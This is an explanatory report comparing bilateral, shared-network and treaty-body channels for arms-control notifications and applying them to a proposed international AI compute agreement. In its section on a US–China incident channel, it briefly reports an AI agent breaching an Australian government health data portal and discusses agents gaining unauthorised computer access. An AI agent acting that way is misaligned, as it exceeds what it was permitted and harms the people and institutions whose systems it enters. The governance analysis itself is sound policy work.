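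| Part of the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RNC | The Russian National Center sent it (ANC would mean the American one) |
| SOA | It belongs to New START, which covers "strategic offensive arms" |
| 21 | The year is 2021 |
| 0412 | It is number 412 in that year's sequence |
| 9 | It uses format 9, for solid-fuelled missiles leaving a factory |

Every format has the same five parts: the code, references to earlier notifications, the content, remarks, and a closing line that repeats the code. If the closing line is missing, the reader knows the message is incomplete.

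The notices were useful because the other side could learn from them where to look. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its plant at Votkinsk, which gave the United States time to watch by satellite, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A format 9 notice gave the missile's type, its unique identifier and the date it would leave. When the missile reached a base, Russia reported the change in format 3, with the same identifier and the new total for that base. American inspectors who later visited could look for that identifier, and if they found a missile that was not in any notice, they would have had grounds to ask where it came from.

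The formats also included a way for a side to report that it found a notice unclear, and the other side then had to clarify it. If no format suited the information, a side could send it in a more general notification or raise the problem in the treaty's commission.

The United States and Russia had exchanged 21,727 notifications and conducted 328 inspections under New START by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about six notifications a day for ten years. Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic, but notifications continued, with nearly 860 in the six months before that count. At that pace, the total would have passed 25,000 before Russia stopped sending notifications in February 2023.

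### What remains since New START expired

Russia suspended New START on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. The United States withheld its 1 March data update, then stopped sending its own treaty notifications on 1 June.

The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the information the United States lost about Russia's nuclear forces. The department reported that the United States had eliminated six of its own land-based missiles in 2024, but it had no comparable figures for Russia. It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year and could not determine whether it had. Satellites can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. Russia used to declare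 the number at each base, and inspectors could check one missile per visit. The department concedes that some uncertainty would have remained even with this information.

The line stayed open after the suspension, and Russia continued to staff its centre. Before the suspension, Russia sent more than 1,000 messages a year, according to TIME. Officials expected less than a tenth of the 2019 total afterwards, mostly notices of missile launches.

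New START expired on 5 February 2026. Three older agreements do not depend on it, and neither side is publicly known to have withdrawn from them:

- The 1987 agreement on the centres has no end date, and either side must give 12 months' notice to leave it.
- An agreement of 1988, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches through the centres.
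- The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers.

On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst, Igor Korotchenko, urged both countries to keep sending launch notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). He presented the notices as part of New START, but the 1988 agreement separately requires them. Russia's foreign ministry said in August 2026 that it still sent them to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet and the ministry has an interest in looking responsible, but the ministry's statement fits what American officials told TIME three years earlier.

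Like the OSCE network, the line probably survived because the states had not tied it to a single treaty. The two governments could use it again for a new agreement. Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreement on that need falls far short of a treaty with formats and inspections.

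### One office for several channels

The American centre also handles the OSCE's traffic. The State Department says it became the American connection to the network in November 1991. This supports that month's trade report that the equipment was already in place, although the OSCE dates the network to 1992. By the mid-1990s the Russian centre was doing the same job for Moscow.

The American office has added other channels over the years.

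| Correspondent | Link or first use | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1988 | Nuclear treaties, missile launches, exercises |
| OSCE states | 1991 | Vienna Document, CFE Treaty, Open Skies |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | 1994–95 | Nuclear treaties inherited from the Soviet Union |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 1997 | Notifications under the chemical weapons ban |
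| Hague Code of Conduct contact point in Vienna | 2010 | Notices of missile and space launches, by e-mail |
| IAEA | 2010 | Notices of visits by nuclear inspectors |

*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that by 2023 the centre was exchanging messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, including some on cyber security. It was still working around the clock in December 2024, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024).

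A bilateral line, a shared network and reports to a treaty body can therefore all be handled at the same desk. Staffing a desk around the clock is expensive, and a government that already does so for one agreement may not need another night shift for the next. It would need only training and perhaps another terminal. However, a fire or power cut in that office could interrupt every channel at once, which makes the back-up sites more important.

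### Counting the links

If every state in a group of n has a private line to every other, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 lines, because each state needs n − 1 lines and each line serves two states. With a central server, or hub, each state needs only one connection, so the group needs n.

| States | Separate links between all pairs | Connections to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
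| 57 | 1,596 | 57 |

For two states, a direct line is simpler because a hub would add a server and someone to run it. Three states need three connections either way. Beyond that, the number of direct links grows much faster than the number of hub connections. If a 58th state joined the OSCE, it would need 57 new direct links, or one connection to a hub.

The count exaggerates the difference in cost, though. A link in 1987 required satellite circuits and matching machines, but today it can be a software connection over the internet, and one computer can handle dozens of them. The American centre and its counterpart in Kazakhstan moved their link to an internet-based private network in 2011.

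Under the 1987 method of exchanging encryption keys, the 57 OSCE states would have had to make 3,192 deliveries every time they changed their keys. Modern public-key encryption avoids most of this work. Each state publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it and keeps secret the matching key that decrypts them. Fifty-seven public keys are then enough, provided every state can be sure they are genuine.

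Staffing is expensive whichever method states choose. Someone has to agree on procedures with each partner, test the link and telephone the other side when it fails. Handling several languages adds to the work. American watch officers deal with notifications in six languages, according to the US State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, and the centre has experimented with machine translation in case it needs more languages than it can staff day and night. Fixed formats also help, since a computer can sometimes translate the whole notice.

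Not every pair of states needs a link. After the Soviet Union broke up, five states took part in the START treaty on nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Linking every pair would have taken ten links, but the United States met its own needs with four. It wanted to know what was happening to the former Soviet missiles in each country, and for that it did not need Belarus and Kazakhstan to be linked to each other.

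The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are a harder case. Breaking Defense reported that in June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, proposed that they formally agree to notify each other of missile launches. Connecting all five would take ten bilateral links or a hub with five connections. Two of the ten pairs already had launch notification arrangements, the United States with Russia and Russia with China. The United States, Russia, Britain and France also take part in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement that includes launch notices, but China does not. The main obstacle is China's reluctance, which a better network would not remove.

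### When different states receive different messages

Separate links also make it easier for a state to give others conflicting information. It could declare 400 missiles to one neighbour and 450 to another, and neither would have an obvious reason to doubt the figure it received. The neighbours would find the difference only if they compared figures, and under a rule like the one in the 1987 agreement, they would need the sender's permission first.

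The sender might also have made an honest mistake. Suppose clerks type each notice by hand and make an error in one out of every 500. If they type the same notice for 56 governments, there is about an 11 per cent chance that at least one copy will be wrong:

1 − (499/500)⁵⁶ ≈ 0.11

Software can prevent this by sending one text over all 56 links, but it cannot stop a government from deliberately writing two.

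All addressees of a message on the OSCE network receive the same text, but a sender could send one version to its allies and another to its rivals. The central log should record both messages, though the OSCE's technical requirements don't assign anyone to compare them. A shared database protects better against this because every government with access sees the same entry.

States that prefer separate links can get some of this protection by comparing digital fingerprints. A computer derives a short code from a text, and changing even one digit gives a completely different code. Two recipients can compare codes to confirm that they have the same declaration without showing it to each other. This works only if the sender uses exactly the same text for both. The sender should also add random characters to the text, because otherwise an outsider who obtained the code for a simple declaration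 could try every plausible number of missiles until one matched.

Without an agreed list of recipients and an agreed deadline, a state can also choose which governments to notify and how far ahead. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile in the South Pacific several hours after notifying Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). Gokce (2026) reports in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* that the United States and 40 other countries, including the Marshall Islands and Palau, called the following month for at least 24 hours' notice. They wanted notices to include the missile class, launch area, time window and planned trajectory. China's disarmament ambassador rejected the appeal and described his country's notices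 as a matter of goodwill.

The OSCE's experience shows that one failure in a hub can cut off every state, and that all the states depend on whoever runs the server. With bilateral lines, a break between two capitals leaves the other 1,595 lines working.

Upgrades are also easier between two states. When the United States and Russia agreed in the 1990s to replace their fax machines with equipment for sending scanned files, only those two governments had to consent. In the OSCE, any participating State can block such a decision. The bilateral advantage shrinks as a government adds links, because a government with 56 separate lines might have to negotiate 56 upgrades.

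### Reporting to a body that checks

The OSCE delivers declarations and leaves governments to judge them, while a treaty body such as the IAEA collects declarations and judges them itself. Almost every country has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and those countries must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Their nuclear plants keep accounts of what they receive, use and ship, and their governments report the totals. Inspectors then compare the reports with what they measure on site. If one plant reports shipping 510 kilograms of uranium and another reports receiving 500, the IAEA has to find out what happened to the other 10.

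Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Although the United States is a nuclear-armed state, it has a protocol too, but it can keep inspectors away from military sites. In November 2010, the US government received notice through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center of the first visit under its protocol.

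Other governments do not normally see the detailed declarations. The IAEA's standard agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns, except for specific information that its Board of Governors or staff need for their work. A government therefore learns whether the inspectors found a problem in a neighbour's nuclear programme, but cannot repeat the calculation itself. This confidentiality protects industrial secrets and keeps plant layouts from hostile neighbours. It also requires more trust than the OSCE network does, because states must rely on the inspectors' judgement as well as their ability to keep secrets.

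The IAEA shares accident reports much more widely. Under a convention agreed after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, a country whose nuclear accident could spread radiation across a border must notify the agency and any state that might be affected. The notice gives the time, the place and the suspected amount of radioactivity. The IAEA passes it on to the other parties and its member states, which can follow events on a restricted website. Secrecy would defeat the purpose, since a neighbour may have only hours to warn people to stay indoors. The same organisation can keep one kind of report closed and circulate another widely, as long as the rules separate the two from the start.

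The OPCW, the Hague-based body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, takes a middle course. States declare any chemical weapons they hold and report every year on certain industrial chemicals that could be used to make them. They can submit these declarations through the Secure Information Exchange, the OPCW's encrypted online system. The sender marks confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected, and the marking determines how OPCW staff must handle it. Other member states have a right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to see the declarations, but they must protect them in the same way. A government can read its rival's declarations and also rely on OPCW inspectors to check them.

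This right can make companies nervous because production figures that help inspectors may also help competitors. States with similar worries about chip factories or data centres might prefer the IAEA's stricter rule.

Treaty bodies also show that a central system can work without consensus. OPCW members try to reach consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail. In April 2021 they voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation, over Russia's opposition, after investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons. Russia could have blocked a similar OSCE decision about the network. Majority voting makes decisions harder to block, but a government that expects to lose votes may refuse to join or may stop cooperating.

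No organisation can make a government report honestly or admit inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Iran suspended its cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In both cases the agency kept its records and continued its work in other countries, but its knowledge of North Korea and Iran began to go out of date.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

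The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, in force since 2002, has a central contact point but no inspectors. Participating states promise to give notice of launches and to publish or exchange information on their missile and space programmes each year. Austria, the contact point, receives the notices in Vienna and makes them available to the other participants, much as the Dutch foreign ministry once ran the OSCE's server for everyone.

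The joint statement of August 2026 lists 145 participating states, according to RTTNews' *US And Allies Call On All Countries To Notify Ahead* (2026), while Eurasia Review gives 140. Either way, the Code reaches far more countries than the OSCE at little cost. The American centre sent its first notice by e-mail on 13 May 2010, a day before the space shuttle Atlantis took off. The notices are open to all participants but not to the public. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not take part, so they have no automatic right to see them.

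Austria does not check whether launch notices are accurate. Large powers can watch a launch with their own satellites and radar, but many other participants have neither. The arrangement also depends on one government's willingness to do the work, and states that distrust Austria would have little reason to join. It works partly because a launch notice reveals little beyond what other countries would learn the next day.

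### How the designs compare

The Code is closer to a small shared network than to a treaty body, so the last column below describes only the IAEA and the OPCW. Governments can also combine the designs, for instance by sending routine declarations to a treaty body and using a shared network for urgent questions.

| | Bilateral centres | Shared network, as in the OSCE | Treaty body with inspectors |
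|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | High, with a direct line and staff on duty at all hours | High for all connected states, if someone in each capital reads the message | High for accidents; routine declarations can take weeks or months |
| Confidentiality | Strong, since only two governments need to see the text | Depends on the addressees and on whether the operator can decrypt messages | Depends on the rules; the IAEA withholds nuclear declarations from other states, while the OPCW lets members see chemical ones |
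| Equal access | Poor for other states, which may receive a different message or none | Good when the sender addresses everyone | Good at the OPCW; under IAEA safeguards, states mostly see conclusions |
| Verification | The two states use their own satellites and any inspections they have agreed | States inspect each other within yearly limits | The body's own inspectors check for everyone |
| Survival of a political break | The US–Russian line survived, but most of its traffic stopped | Other states can continue, but a dispute can block money and upgrades | The body keeps its records and works elsewhere, but a state can expel its inspectors |

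## Would an AI compute agreement need a shared channel?

Researchers have worked out in some detail what governments could declare to each other about AI chips and how inspectors could check those declarations. They have written much less about how governments would send them to each other.

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many small data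 centres as well as large ones.

Members would report to a new office, the Coalition Technical Body. It would receive:

- a register of each member's clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected
- an updated register at least every 90 days
- notice at least 14 days before any chips move, at home or abroad, so that it can approve the transfer
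- a report before any large training run, the computation that gives an AI system its abilities

The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members would have no right to see all of it, although the two leading states could invite some of them to particular discussions and show them sensitive information. Malaysia might therefore never see the American and Chinese registers, even though both countries would receive Malaysia's.

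Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mainly consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They would combine self-reporting to locate chips with visits by inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras. Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal instead relies on a central international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

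*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on checking compliance and describes six largely independent ways to do it, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence. States would report how they used large numbers of chips, preferably with technology that keeps companies' models, data and code secret. The MIRI draft cites both verification reports, and a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, for its methods of finding and monitoring chips.

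Neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart name a channel for declarations in their summaries. The MIRI draft requires secure reporting channels for whistleblowers and requires national channels to work with the central one. It makes the technical body the "central point for receiving declarations" from governments but doesn't specify how governments should send them. By contrast, the states that adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 annexed a technical description of their network to it.

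The omission is understandable in a draft that nobody is negotiating yet. But the choice of channel would partly determine who sees a declaration and who can later prove what it said.

### What exists in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

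The two governments describe the channel in slightly different words. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The difference may be only branding. A bigger problem is that the White House announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count, or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet.

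The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, paraphrased US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and are expected to meet in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government is publicly known to have opened the channel by the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

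Much of the remaining work is domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff. If a company waited three days to tell its own government, the other government would get the warning three days late, even over an instant connection.

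The threshold will be hard to set. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's test, an agent that broke into a government website without doing damage might not count.

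A line used only for emergencies would also be silent most of the time, so its staff would get little practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The American and Russian nuclear centres developed that habit through routine treaty notifications. Regular chip declarations could build the same habit on an AI channel. All three writers work for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

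Two related ideas concern the military use of AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In 2025 Miotto proposed adapting the Vienna Document to military AI. A compute agreement would need different information, because an army can put AI in a weapon with very few chips, and a company can own 100,000 chips without having any military customers. Its notices would describe a data centre's size and location, while a notice about a weapon might describe what the weapon can do without a human order.

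### Four kinds of message

States in a compute agreement would probably send each other four main kinds of message. The time limits for registers and transfers below come from the MIRI draft, and the other entries are suggestions.

| Message | Who needs it | How fast | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of data centres and chips | Inspectors need all of it; other parties need at least a summary | Every 90 days | Serial numbers, chip connections, customers, locations of smaller sites |
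| Notice of a chip transfer | The sending and receiving states, and anyone who has to approve it | 14 days ahead | Route, date and carrier |
| Notice of new construction | Every party | Several months ahead | The owner's business plans and customers |
| Urgent incident report | Every state that the incident could harm | Within hours | Software weaknesses, details of the company's model |

Like the OSCE's annual exchange, the register contains a lot of data, and a delay of a day or two would do little harm. A data centre with 100,000 chips, for example, has 100,000 serial numbers. States could deliver the register on an encrypted disc if they had to.

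Keeping the data secret would be a bigger problem than sending it quickly. A competitor could tell from how the chips were connected what kind of work a data centre was built for. Negotiators could divide the register so that every party saw the number of chips in each region and only inspectors saw the rest. The MIRI draft cites a precedent in START I, the 1991 US–Soviet nuclear treaty, which had a separate classified agreement on the coordinates and layouts of weapons sites.

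Keeping the locations of the largest data centres secret would achieve little. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Declarations would therefore reveal the most about smaller sites, whose owners would also give up the most secrecy.

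Transfer notices should go to fewer governments. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, a shipment of 2,000 H100s would be worth about $62 million. If twenty governments knew its route two weeks ahead, a thief or smuggler could look for an informant in any of them. Parties that didn't receive the notice could wait for the next register and use the serial numbers to check that the chips had arrived, much as American inspectors used the identifiers on Russian missiles.

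The MIRI draft's rules on chips do not require notice of construction, so the technical body might first hear of a data centre when its chips were about to arrive. Earlier notice would give other states time to ask questions before the owner had spent most of the money. Companies might object that it could help competitors outbid them for land or electricity. A reasonable compromise would be to require notice when the owner applies for planning permission or a grid connection, since some of the plan is often public by then.

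Urgent incident reports are the only kind of message that clearly requires staff around the clock, and they are also the kind where a US–China channel would leave out the most people. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, according to VOA. Nothing announced about the US–China channel would require either government to warn Australia about such a breach.

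An incident report could help attackers if it describes a software weakness to twenty governments before anyone has fixed it. The sender could give everyone a short alert and share the technical details only with the affected states.

Some information should not go over the channel. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to show the technical body all the code and data for a large training run. Inspectors could read the code and data at the data centre, with a log of who had looked at what, but could not take the files away. That would be safer than sending a company's most valuable secrets to another country.

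### Notice of a new data centre

Suppose the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia have signed a compute agreement. On 1 February 2028, Malaysia gives notice of a new data centre. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | MY-2028-0007 | All parties |
| Region | Johor | All parties |
| Exact coordinates | (withheld here) | Inspectors |
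| Planned chips | 30,000 H100-equivalents | All parties |
| Planned power supply | 42 megawatts | All parties |
| Owner | A Malaysian cloud company | All parties |
| Main customers | Two foreign companies | Inspectors |
| Construction starts | 1 June 2028 | All parties |
| First chips arrive | 1 September 2029 | All parties |

The power figure is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. In July the owner raises the planned number of chips to 50,000, which would need about 70 megawatts, and Malaysia sends a correction.

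With bilateral links, Malaysia sends the first notice and the correction four times each. Japan's copy of the correction gets lost, so Japan still believes that Malaysia plans 30,000 chips, while South Korea has the new figure. When Japanese analysts see a power line big enough for 70 megawatts, they may suspect Malaysia of hiding something. They can ask Malaysia, or compare copies with South Korea if the rules let them share the notice. With five parties, a few phone calls should settle this.

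On a shared network, Malaysia sends each message once. The server forwards it to the other four and reports that Japan's copy of the correction has not arrived. If Japan later complains, the log shows when Malaysia sent the new figure. All four recipients get the same text if Malaysia addresses them all in one message, but they still have to decide whether to believe it.

If the states have a treaty body, Malaysia sends the notice and the correction there, including the fields that only inspectors may see. Depending on the rules, Japan may receive the open fields, a summary or only the inspectors' conclusion. Once the building opens, the body can visit and count the chips. If it finds 50,000, Japan can be fairly confident of that number without seeing the customers' names. But if the body doesn't share the notice, Japan cannot compare it with its own satellite pictures.

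Five states can manage without a network, as the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. They gave each other inventories of their large warships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. A compute agreement would produce many more messages, but computers could handle most of them.

Suppose fifteen more states join. The table shows how the work grows if every state also updates its register four times a year.

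| | Bilateral links | Shared network | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Malaysia sends one notice, with 5 parties | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Times Malaysia sends one notice, with 20 parties | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Registers that all the states send in a year, with 5 parties | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Registers that all the states send in a year, with 20 parties | 1,520 | 80 | 80 |
| What Japan sees | The copy that Malaysia sent to it | The same notice as every other addressee | As much as the body's rules allow |
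| What Malaysia can prove | That each state confirmed its own copy, if it did | When each state's copy arrived | When the body received the notice |
| What Japan can prove to the others | Little, since it could have altered its copy | What the log recorded | What the body certified |

Software can easily send 1,520 registers. The bigger problem is that each pair of states might develop its own version of the format, follow different rules about who may see what, or forget to pass on a correction. Japan would have to compare its copy with those of up to eighteen other recipients to know that Malaysia had told them all the same thing. A shared format would solve part of this problem even if states kept their bilateral links.

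### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

A state might fear that the operator of a shared network will alter its messages or later rewrite the log. Digital signatures and an append-only log can greatly reduce both risks.

Malaysia signs its notices with a private key and gives the other states the matching public key in advance, perhaps through its embassies, so they can check the signatures. If the operator changed 30,000 to 50,000 in a notice, the signature would no longer match the text, and the operator could not produce a valid new one without Malaysia's private key.

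Signatures also expose a sender that gives different states different figures. If Malaysia signs a notice to Japan for 30,000 chips and one to China for 50,000 under the same reference number, Japan and China can compare them, and anyone can check that both came from Malaysia. This works equally well over bilateral links, so a group of states that signed every message could do without a shared network for longer than a group that didn't.

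Each entry in the log has a digital fingerprint, which the computer calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the operator alters or deletes entry 412 a year later, every fingerprint after it changes. A state that saved one of those later fingerprints can see that it no longer matches the log. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to help catch falsely issued security certificates.

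The operator could still keep two logs and show one to China and the other to everyone else. The states can guard against this by comparing their latest fingerprints over another route. One common method produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, which two officials could read to each other over the telephone.

This kind of log can also protect companies' secrets. Malaysia could enter only the fingerprint of its full register, after adding random characters so that nobody could guess the contents, and keep the register itself in Kuala Lumpur. If inspectors came to Johor six months later, Malaysia would show them the pages for that site. With a version of the method that handles each site separately, the inspectors could confirm that Malaysia had fixed those pages before it knew which site they would visit. The other nineteen states would never see the serial numbers.

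None of this stops the operator from delaying a message or refusing to accept it. With a signed receipt, Malaysia could show that the operator had accepted the notice and failed to deliver it. If the operator refused to give one, Malaysia would have to send the notice another way.

Keys can also be stolen. Scher and Thiergart discuss this danger for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Similarly, a thief with Malaysia's key could sign false notices. Malaysia could also disown a notice it regretted by falsely claiming that its key had been stolen. The states would need a quick way to cancel a key and a rule for notices already signed with it.

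A signature also doesn't show that a notice is true. If Malaysia signed a notice for 30,000 chips and installed 50,000, the signature would prove only that Malaysia had made the false claim. If it never declared the data centre, the log would have no entry to examine. States would have to trust the operator much less, but each other as much as before.

### The case for a US–China link

Bilateral links are enough if two states have nearly all the chips that matter. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only part of the world's AI supercomputers, and the shares have probably changed since early 2025. But if they are still roughly right, an agreement between the two countries would cover about nine-tenths of the total.

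A bilateral agreement would also be quicker to start. The two governments already plan an incident channel and could add chip declarations to it. They could change the format without asking anyone else, and fewer people would see companies' secrets.

The weakness of this argument is that a small share of a large stock can still be a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues make this point about unmonitored chips, and say that the danger comes from their absolute number. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and they estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days:

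2 years × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days

Many countries could host 1,000 chips. If the limit were a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, reaching it in the same 12 days would take 100,000 H100s, which far fewer countries could host. The need for other parties therefore depends heavily on the limit, and a loose one might concern only the United States, China and a few others.

Chips in other countries also make it harder to decide who should declare them. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. It now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the United States and China declared only the chips on their own territory,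 a cluster that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would be missing from both lists. They could agree to also declare the chips their companies own or rent abroad, but inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to enter.

### The case for a shared channel

Countries like Malaysia would have good reasons to want a shared channel once they joined. A government that hosts chips for both American and Chinese customers could face accusations from either side. If it sends Washington and Beijing the same notice at the same time, neither can accuse it of telling the other more. Japan and South Korea would also have a stake in what Malaysia declares, even though they could not verify much of it.

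The OSCE network could not serve an AI compute agreement as it stands, because China, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia are not OSCE participating States. It was built for military notifications but has since taken on cyber security, so this kind of network can carry other subjects. The parties to a compute agreement would have to build a new network or adapt a different one. They could borrow the OSCE's rules on formats, delivery confirmations and costs, but would be wise to choose a different rule for approving upgrades.

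The two largest powers might resist a shared network, because they would be expected to declare their own data centres to eighteen smaller states, any of which might leak the details. The MIRI draft avoids this by sending everything to the United States and China and guaranteeing the others much less. It relies on access to chips to attract the other states, since non-members generally could not buy them. That may be enough for a country that badly needs chips, but South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory for AI chips, could probably demand to see more in return for joining.

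A shared channel also could not make anyone answer, as Ukraine found in February 2022. A government that did not want to discuss a secret data centre could ignore questions about it.

### The case for a treaty body

Some rules require someone to make a decision. Under the MIRI draft, for example, chips may not move until the technical body approves the transfer. A network could deliver the request to twenty governments, but they would still need a way to agree on an answer within 14 days. A technical office could decide in that time more easily than a committee of diplomats.

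Most of the twenty states would also struggle to check declarations on their own. The United States and China have satellites and large intelligence services, and under the MIRI draft each would be expected to run its own verification effort. Malaysia would depend much more on inspectors. Companies might also prefer inspectors, since keeping the register in one office with strict rules could be safer than giving copies to twenty ministries.

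The inspectors would need to be independent enough to be trusted. In the MIRI draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But the United States and China must both agree to that decision, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The two countries would also fund the technical body and choose its head. Smaller states might reasonably see the body as serving the two leading powers.

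A treaty body could also deal with Taiwan more easily than a network of states could. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so an agreement that could not track its production would have a large gap. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would probably refuse to let it join a network of states as an equal. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

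A treaty body would still need a secure way to receive declarations, as the OPCW does for chemicals, and the body would take time to set up. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. States could begin by sending each other signed declarations in an agreed format. When the body opened, they could start sending it new declarations and give it the earlier ones. Its staff could check the signatures on those themselves.
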